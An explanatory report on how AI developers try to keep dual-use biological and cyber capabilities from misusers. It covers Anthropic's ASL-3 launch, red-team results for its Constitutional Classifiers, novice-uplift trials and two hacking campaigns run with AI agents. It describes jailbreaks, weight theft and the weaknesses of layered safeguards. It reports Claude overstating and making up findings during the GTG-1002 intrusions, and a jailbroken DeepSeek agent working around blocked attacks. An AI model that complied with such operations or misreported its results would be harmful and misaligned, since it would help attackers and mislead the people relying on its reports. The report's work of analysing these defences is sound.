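# Dual-use AI models and launch safeguards: can they keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors while developers race?

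## Dual-use capabilities and the safeguards applied at launch

A general-purpose AI model learns biology, chemistry and programming from much the same text that students and professionals learn from. Some of the abilities it gains are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Biology and computer security cause the most worry. A model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a model that finds software flaws can do so for attackers as well as defenders.

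Developers respond with launch safeguards, meaning any measures in place when a model is released that aim to keep its dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. They act this early because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues, nobody can wait for severe harm to occur before choosing a remedy.

### Telling dangerous help from useful help

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry and which causes fever and severe pain, in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work could make the virus more dangerous, though according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*, the company accepted that it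 could also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

Someone who asks a model to scan a private code base for common vulnerabilities could be testing their own company's product or taking the first step of a break-in. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give this example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*.

Safe and dangerous work is harder to separate in security than in biology. Most biologists' questions have little to do with making a pathogen spread better, so a developer can block some topics without affecting most users, though this will also block some real research, as the chikungunya case shows. In security, attackers and defenders share the core task of finding flaws, and defenders often also need working attack code to prove that a flaw is real.

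Asking users why they want an answer does not help much, since a malicious user can lie. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, purely because the opening words differed. They prefer to judge a request by its technical content: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how bad that attack could be, how much expertise the answer would replace, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Developers can tune these criteria, but someone still has to decide how much defensive value to give up.

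How much an answer matters also depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures uplift by how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. The result depends on the baseline. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists this definition alongside those of other companies.

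Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models, search engines and textbooks. If a developer releases a model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work one month after a rival released its equal, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though the uplift over the tools of 2021 is large. Each release also lowers the marginal risk of the next one, so if developers rely on this measure, the total risk can grow large through a series of releases that each look harmless.

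### Five routes to a misuser

A dangerous capability can reach the wrong person in five ways.

1. Getting past the safeguards of a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's computers and that users reach over the internet. The usual means is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.
2. Posing as a legitimate user. Some of Anthropic's most sensitive biological cases involved working scientists, a few of them possibly state-supported, as The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* recounts. Some users had evaded the company's country restrictions and tried to conceal the purpose of their research. Anthropic said it could not always determine whether the work was legitimate.
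3. Stealing the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model with no developer in between.
4. Downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published those parameters for anyone to run and alter. Such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, estimated.
5. Waiting until a less careful developer reaches the same capability. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is the adaptation buffer, in which society can prepare defences. Safeguards at the leading developer can protect that interval, and they cannot make it permanent.

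*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) already discussed theft of weights, limits on open release and reckless developers. The boundaries between these problems blur in practice. Anthropic's 2026 report includes a case of illicit distillation, a covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model. The people behind such a campaign pose as customers and obtain something close to stolen weights. Responsibility for an attack can also be shared. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to one.

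### The layers of safeguard

Two surveys describe the safeguards developers use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes its members' practices. It is an insiders' account, but fairly candid about limits. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, sorts current practice into three levels. Data filtering and later training act on the model, monitoring and access control act on its deployment, and tests before release inform the decision whether to deploy it. The layers are described below in the order a developer applies them.

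Developers first filter the training data, removing material on weapons development, for example, before the model learns from it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that it can make open-weight models more resistant to harmful tampering. Of the safeguards discussed here, only filtering offers lasting protection in a stolen or downloaded copy, because the model never learned the removed material.

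Filtering training data still leaves gaps. A user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training, and a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. The Forum also expects that removing all dual-use material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that testing different filters is slow and expensive. Filtering looks less promising for security than for biology, because the ability to attack software grows out of the ability to write it, and few developers would sell a model that cannot program.

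The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of declining harmful requests, then reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge, which jailbreaks exploit. Anyone who has the weights can exploit it too, because, according to the Forum, training the model on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusal training. Someone who convincingly poses as a legitimate user may not need to defeat the safeguard, because the model is supposed to help people who ask reasonable questions.

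A safety classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Some classifiers are language models instructed to look for harm; others are specially trained and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. The kind that needs the least computation, a linear probe, reads the main model's internal activations and adds almost no delay. Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for most harmful requests in a field, although the strength of such results depends on the test. Setting any classifier to catch more attacks also makes it refuse more harmless questions. Classifiers protect only hosted models, since people running their own copy have no reason to switch them on.

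Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time, while a classifier may check only one exchange. Reviewers examine flagged activity, and developers ban accounts or move them to weaker models. Reviewers can also find patterns in stored logs that a real-time check misses, such as a harmful project split into pieces that each look innocent. Monitoring reduces privacy, however, and some business customers do not let the developer retain their data at all. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta test of a system designed to address this. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

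Monitoring also has the weakness that it often detects misuse after it has happened. One case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved a group in Yemen that used Claude's programming tool to develop software for a guided rocket. The group got as far as a test firing, which appears to have failed.

The last safeguard is vetted access through a restricted release, in which the developer gives a model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to users it has checked. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a version for a single shared model. A system would sort each answer into a risk category, then check whether the user has the verification that category requires, such as an institutional affiliation. This addresses the problem that a developer cannot tell from a request who is asking. A verified vaccine researcher could get answers about pathogens that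 an unverified user could not.

But a credential shows where someone works, and the working scientists in Anthropic's cases might well have had good credentials. The Forum also suggests that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for users who handle classified or sensitive information, so some of the people with the fewest restrictions could also have the least oversight. Vetting also doesn't prevent misuse of stolen weights, open-weight models or models from a rival that doesn't vet its users.

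### When the safeguards become mandatory

Developers apply stronger safeguards to models with more dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers typically publish these thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them, in a frontier safety policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) refers to abilities that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without additional safeguards. The developer first tests for such abilities. If it finds them, it adds protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release at its "High" level and during development at its "Critical" level. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported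 that in August 2026 the company paused internal work on a model that might have reached "Critical" in security. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. All twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine had conditions for halting a deployment. The policies were largely voluntary, and they left the company that wanted to sell a model to decide whether it was safe enough.

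### The arithmetic of layered defence

Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* concludes that none of the methods it surveys is reliable alone, and developers assume the same when they combine several. The question is how much protection this adds.

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the attacks that defeat the first layer also defeat the other two, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The overall share therefore depends on how often each layer misses the attacks that earlier layers have already missed. If the second and third layers each miss half of those attacks, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the share in the independent case.

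There are good reasons to expect refusals and classifiers to miss some of the same requests. Linder and colleagues describe how developers typically write a policy first, then use data derived from it to train models to refuse or flag requests. A gap in the policy can therefore become a gap in both the refusals and the classifier. Account monitoring draws on different evidence, so it may add more protection than a second classifier with a better score. Because safeguards that pass their own tests can still fail together, the Frontier Model Forum discusses testing them in combination as well as individually.

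Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If monitoring cuts the attacker off after twenty attempts, the chance drops to about 2%, at least until they open another account. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection, a technique that uses crafted inputs to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. That would correspond to roughly 7% per try if the tries were independent, but they are not, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

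Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives a lower combined rate only for the hosted model. When someone has downloaded the weights, the classifier, account monitoring and vetting each miss 100% of attacks, so the combined miss rate is also 100%.

### Two separate questions

Whether safeguards can work is a technical question about miss rates, overlap between layers, and how long dangerous knowledge stays out of models that nobody supervises. Even if safeguards can work, whether a developer facing competition will pay for them depends on its incentives.

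Safeguards burden the developers that apply them. Classifiers use computing power and can slow answers down, strict settings turn away legitimate customers, and limits on a model's abilities can get in the way of commercial aims. Safety requirements can also delay releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements do so, and mentions a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it held back. In the meantime, a rival without those requirements can take the customers. If misusers switch to the rival too, the careful developer bears the full burden of its safeguards but gets only part of the protection.

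A stricter setting on a safety classifier blocks more attacks but also more requests from paying customers. When a safeguard fails an outside test, the cause may be a limit of the technology or the developer's choice of a looser setting to avoid frustrating customers, and outsiders will often be unable to tell which.

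## Claude Opus 4 (May 2025): safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The company did not claim that the model was dangerous. Its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more capable. Earlier Claude models all launched under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. Opus 4 was the first to launch under ASL-3.

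A model crosses the ASL-3 capability threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy also requires the stricter safeguards for any model the company has not yet found to be well below the threshold, so uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough to require them.

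### The evidence for doubt

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already shown some improvement on tests that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model whether or not the tests proved this necessary, partly to get practice. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests. Some outside red-teamers, people invited to probe or attack a developer's model, told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from anything they had tested.

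Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes this design and lists no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Access to the model improved the quality of the plans 2.53-fold, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025). With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could change that figure a lot.

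On short computational biology tasks, however, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7. Red-teamers saw substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but the model also made what Anthropic called "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. In an interview for Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model was close enough to being risky that "we can't rule it out", but he did not claim to know that it was.

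### What ASL-3 required

The deployment half of ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic takes "robust" to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It rejects a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to block every path or work every time.

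Anthropic aimed its safeguards mainly at universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. It expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work is long and often fails. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak that also leaves the model capable enough to help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough, for example if a novice could get a good plan in an afternoon and carry it out without the model.

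The scope was also narrow because at launch the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds the threshold covers. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block only the worst biological weapons, such as those that might cause a pandemic, not every one that could kill. Perrigo added that Anthropic had tried not to hinder legitimate users, since that would make Claude less helpful than its rivals.

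Several other measures back up the classifiers. Slower, more accurate classifiers search stored conversations for jailbreaks. A bounty programme pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Organisations vetted by Anthropic can get exemptions for legitimate work. When someone reports a jailbreak, engineers can retrain the classifier on many variations of it written by a language model. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took under an hour.

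With these measures in place, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Whether that is reassuring depends on the theory above, because a novice who needs help every day for two months would be stuck most of the time, but one who can save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works would lose much less.

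The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit would slow copying and give the company time to notice. The standard is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic judged that it was still vulnerable to states.

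### How the classifiers are trained and placed

The most important safeguard here is a pair of safety classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* a few months before the launch. Nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, so the results come from the developer itself.

Training the classifier starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model with no training in refusal then writes thousands of questions and answers for each category. The developers translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless conversations so that the classifier learns what ordinary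 use looks like. They then train a language model to distinguish permitted from forbidden content. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without having to collect them from real misusers.

One classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore read an answer as it is written instead of waiting for a check on the finished text. Training for this second classifier uses complete answers labelled harmful or harmless, and penalises the gap between its estimate and the label at every token.

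### Attack success and its price

Sharma and colleagues ran two experiments on two different systems, and it is easy to credit one system with the merits of both.

In the first experiment, the team invited 405 red-teamers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai requests, too many for a commercial product.

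The second experiment used a more lenient version that took less computing to run and was trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only refusal training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. The paper therefore shows that one version withstood determined people and another was usable, but not that any single version had both qualities.

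The team also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. These succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, and refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding a classifier that screened requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second that screened answers cut it to 0.5%. The second classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the successful prompts that got past the first.

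Before the launch, Anthropic also held a public challenge, again with earlier classifiers and questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four got past them on all eight. Universal jailbreaks therefore existed, but finding one took about 50 hours of skilled work on average.

A jailbreak can also make the model perform worse. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training, but none in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak built by an expert. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. With only eight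 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the jailbreak gave no help, and Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

The average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. After Anthropic retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks, as described above, the classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. A working biologist might run into these classifiers often, while someone who uses Claude to write emails probably never will.

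### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that further attacks had exposed a weakness in the original design. It judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange that looked harmful only when both were read together. The attacks also made the model less capable, some much more than others. On a test of graduate-level science, one cut Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and another only to 49%. A better attack might reduce the model's capability even less.

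The team replaced the classifier on requests with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. This caught more attacks but took 50% more computing. To reduce that, they added a small classifier that screens every exchange and a larger one that examines only those the small one flags.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed. For one mid-sized model, the team estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe passes around 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

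final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe's judgements were less closely correlated with the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version with human red-teamers. In the results below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

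| System | Added computing (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The original design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running a model, while the new one adds less than 1%. Developers can no longer say that classifiers of this kind are too expensive to run in a competitive market, at least for a topic as narrow as biological weapons, though computer security is a harder case.

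The gain in robustness is less certain. At the original design's failure rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

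### Did the launch keep Anthropic's promises?

In the September 2023 first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics of the Opus 4 launch argued that Anthropic had not done so. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The reply was accurate, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is nearing the next threshold, and the current policy did not contain them.

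Anthropic never declared Opus 4 to be over the ASL-3 threshold, so one could argue in its defence that the promise was not yet due. This fits the promise's wording but fits its purpose less well, which was to have the next set of safeguards worked out before anyone needed them. That work is just as urgent when a model might be over the threshold.

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard, which no longer requires protection against insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the model weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, calls this exclusion dubious. It probably applies to many employees, and an outsider who breaks into one of their accounts gets the same access. He presumes, plausibly, that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard.

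None of this broke a law, because the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. Still, the company launched its best model with costly safeguards that no regulator had asked for, while competing directly with ChatGPT.

### When safety rests on the safeguards

Other developers soon took a similar position. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, which required safeguards before release. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind and xAI, the developer of Grok, also said that month that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

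OpenAI's approach resembled Anthropic's. Its system first used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology, then one that needed more compute to judge it. But OpenAI measured uplift against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic used those of 2023, so the same model could show large uplift by one company's measure and less by the other's.

Stein-Perlman sees these announcements as a change in the kind of argument developers make. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep those abilities from misusers. Until May 2025 the leading companies made the first argument, and he thought their tests did not support it even then. Once a company makes the second argument, a successful jailbreak counts directly against its claim that the model is safe, as does having the weights stolen or forgetting to turn on the classifiers for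 a product.

By this standard, he found that the companies varied widely. Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. He doubted xAI's claims because its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent, but he acknowledged that xAI might have meant its filters to be narrow. He also thought misuse through a developer's own service was the smaller problem, because companies largely know how to prevent it. He thought none of them could yet protect model weights from a state.

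He was also unsure whether companies kept their safeguards on all the time. That doubt proved reasonable in 2026, when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap that no test of the classifier itself would have found.

### Do novices gain anything in a laboratory?

All of this assumes that a model gives novices real uplift. Soon after the Opus 4 launch, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether the developers' tests could show that. Written tests and plans leave out hands-on skills, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, which people usually learn in person from someone else.

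The best evidence on this point comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial comes close to directly testing the worry behind ASL-3. Participants faced five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a harmless virus. They received goals but no protocols, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

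The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people in either group succeeded that chance could have hidden a considerable effect, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

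They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. The team did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate has some support, since people with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. I think AI probably gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely for people like these.

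AI helps novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Anthropic's own trial provides similar evidence because it assessed written plans. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

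The laboratory trial also provides little evidence about the worst case, because it measured average students working alone in four-hour sessions, and the danger comes from the most capable and determined misusers. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simplified. Better models and more practised users could also change the result. As of October 2026, no team appears to have published a comparable trial with that year's models.

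### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold and covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the expertise needed to design them.

The doubt in 2025 about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the CB-1 threshold has largely gone. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model had probably crossed it and could save even experts substantial time. Given its safeguards, Anthropic still rated the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections as Claude Opus 5.

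The debate is now about the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it but applied protections for both thresholds anyway, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations, which are slow to repeat for each new model.

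Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such weapons projects, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That label is hard to accept in full, because The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold, and the same finding might well have met the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that.

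The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. In September, however, the company said it had strengthened the restrictions on dual-use biological research in its latest models, according to WDBO. It announced this alongside the threat report that described the chikungunya case. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel writes that the report leaves no doubt that people will try to misuse these models, and he is encouraged that Anthropic disrupted every case it described. But the report can only include cases that Anthropic detected, so it doesn't show how many people misused the models undetected.

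## Two hacking campaigns run with AI agents (2025 and 2026)

An AI model can do much of the work of hacking itself when someone runs it as an agent, which means it uses software tools and works through a long task with little supervision. By contrast, a person who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using Claude as an agent and banned their accounts. In November 2026 researchers reported a similar campaign that used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and there is no sign that any provider stepped in.

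### GTG-1002

Anthropic named the first group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports only "a handful" of confirmed intrusions.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators lied about who they were. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking in. Claude searched the networks, did most of the breaking in and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

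When the report came out, outside security researchers questioned that figure and complained that they couldn't check it. Their complaint was fair, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. In one of the report's two worked examples, the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes and Claude spent 1 to 4 hours. In the other, the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes and Claude spent 2 to 6 hours. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples, but that leaves out the effort of building the framework that connected Claude to the hacking tools. The report also doesn't name any victims or list the network addresses, file fingerprints or other traces that security firms usually publish so that others can look for the same attacker.

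Anthropic treats the speed of the requests, several per second at the peak, as proof that the model was working autonomously. The speed is good evidence that nobody was typing them, but weaker evidence of how much judgement Claude supplied, because ordinary scanning software is also fast and the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools that security testers already use. Claude seems to have helped the group work faster and handle more targets at once, with little sign of new methods.

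Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) called this a notable admission. The admission makes the report slightly more credible, since a company that wanted to exaggerate its product's power would have had reason to leave it out. The outline of the campaign is believable, but it depends on one company's reading of its own logs.

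### What Anthropic could do after Claude had complied

Refusal training had failed to stop the operation, but account monitoring caught it because it lasted so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

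A ban cuts off every agent that depends on the account, but it doesn't remove the hackers from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed lasting access on to other teams. The warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did. Anthropic could warn them only because it had records of what the agents had done and to whom.

All this came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic does not give the operation's start date, so outsiders can't work out how long the company took to detect it. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it would have had no direct way of knowing if the same operators had then moved to another developer's model.

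### Operation Snowball

On 8 November 2026 Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, published its research on a campaign it called Operation Snowball. An agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The agent ran on DeepSeek's Flash model with a jailbreak. Malbear discovered the campaign because the attacker had left a working directory open on the internet. The directory contained transcripts of more than 70 sessions, with no refusals in any of them.

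The agent got in through a flaw in a Cisco product that Cisco had fixed in August. It then used two older flaws, catalogued in 2013 and 2020, to get further. When security software blocked one of its attempts, it changed its approach without instructions from the operator.

The operator wrote in Chinese and wrote little, with some messages only two words long. In others, the operator chose which part of the network to attack, put three internal machines off limits or followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. GTG-1002's operators had approved the main steps as they came up, while this one mostly checked on progress later. Anna Pham, Malbear's founder, said the agent had achieved more in two weeks than the operator could have without a team, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. A person still had to build the framework,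 as Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* points out. Malbear thought the activity fitted an operator of Chinese origin but did not link it to a state.

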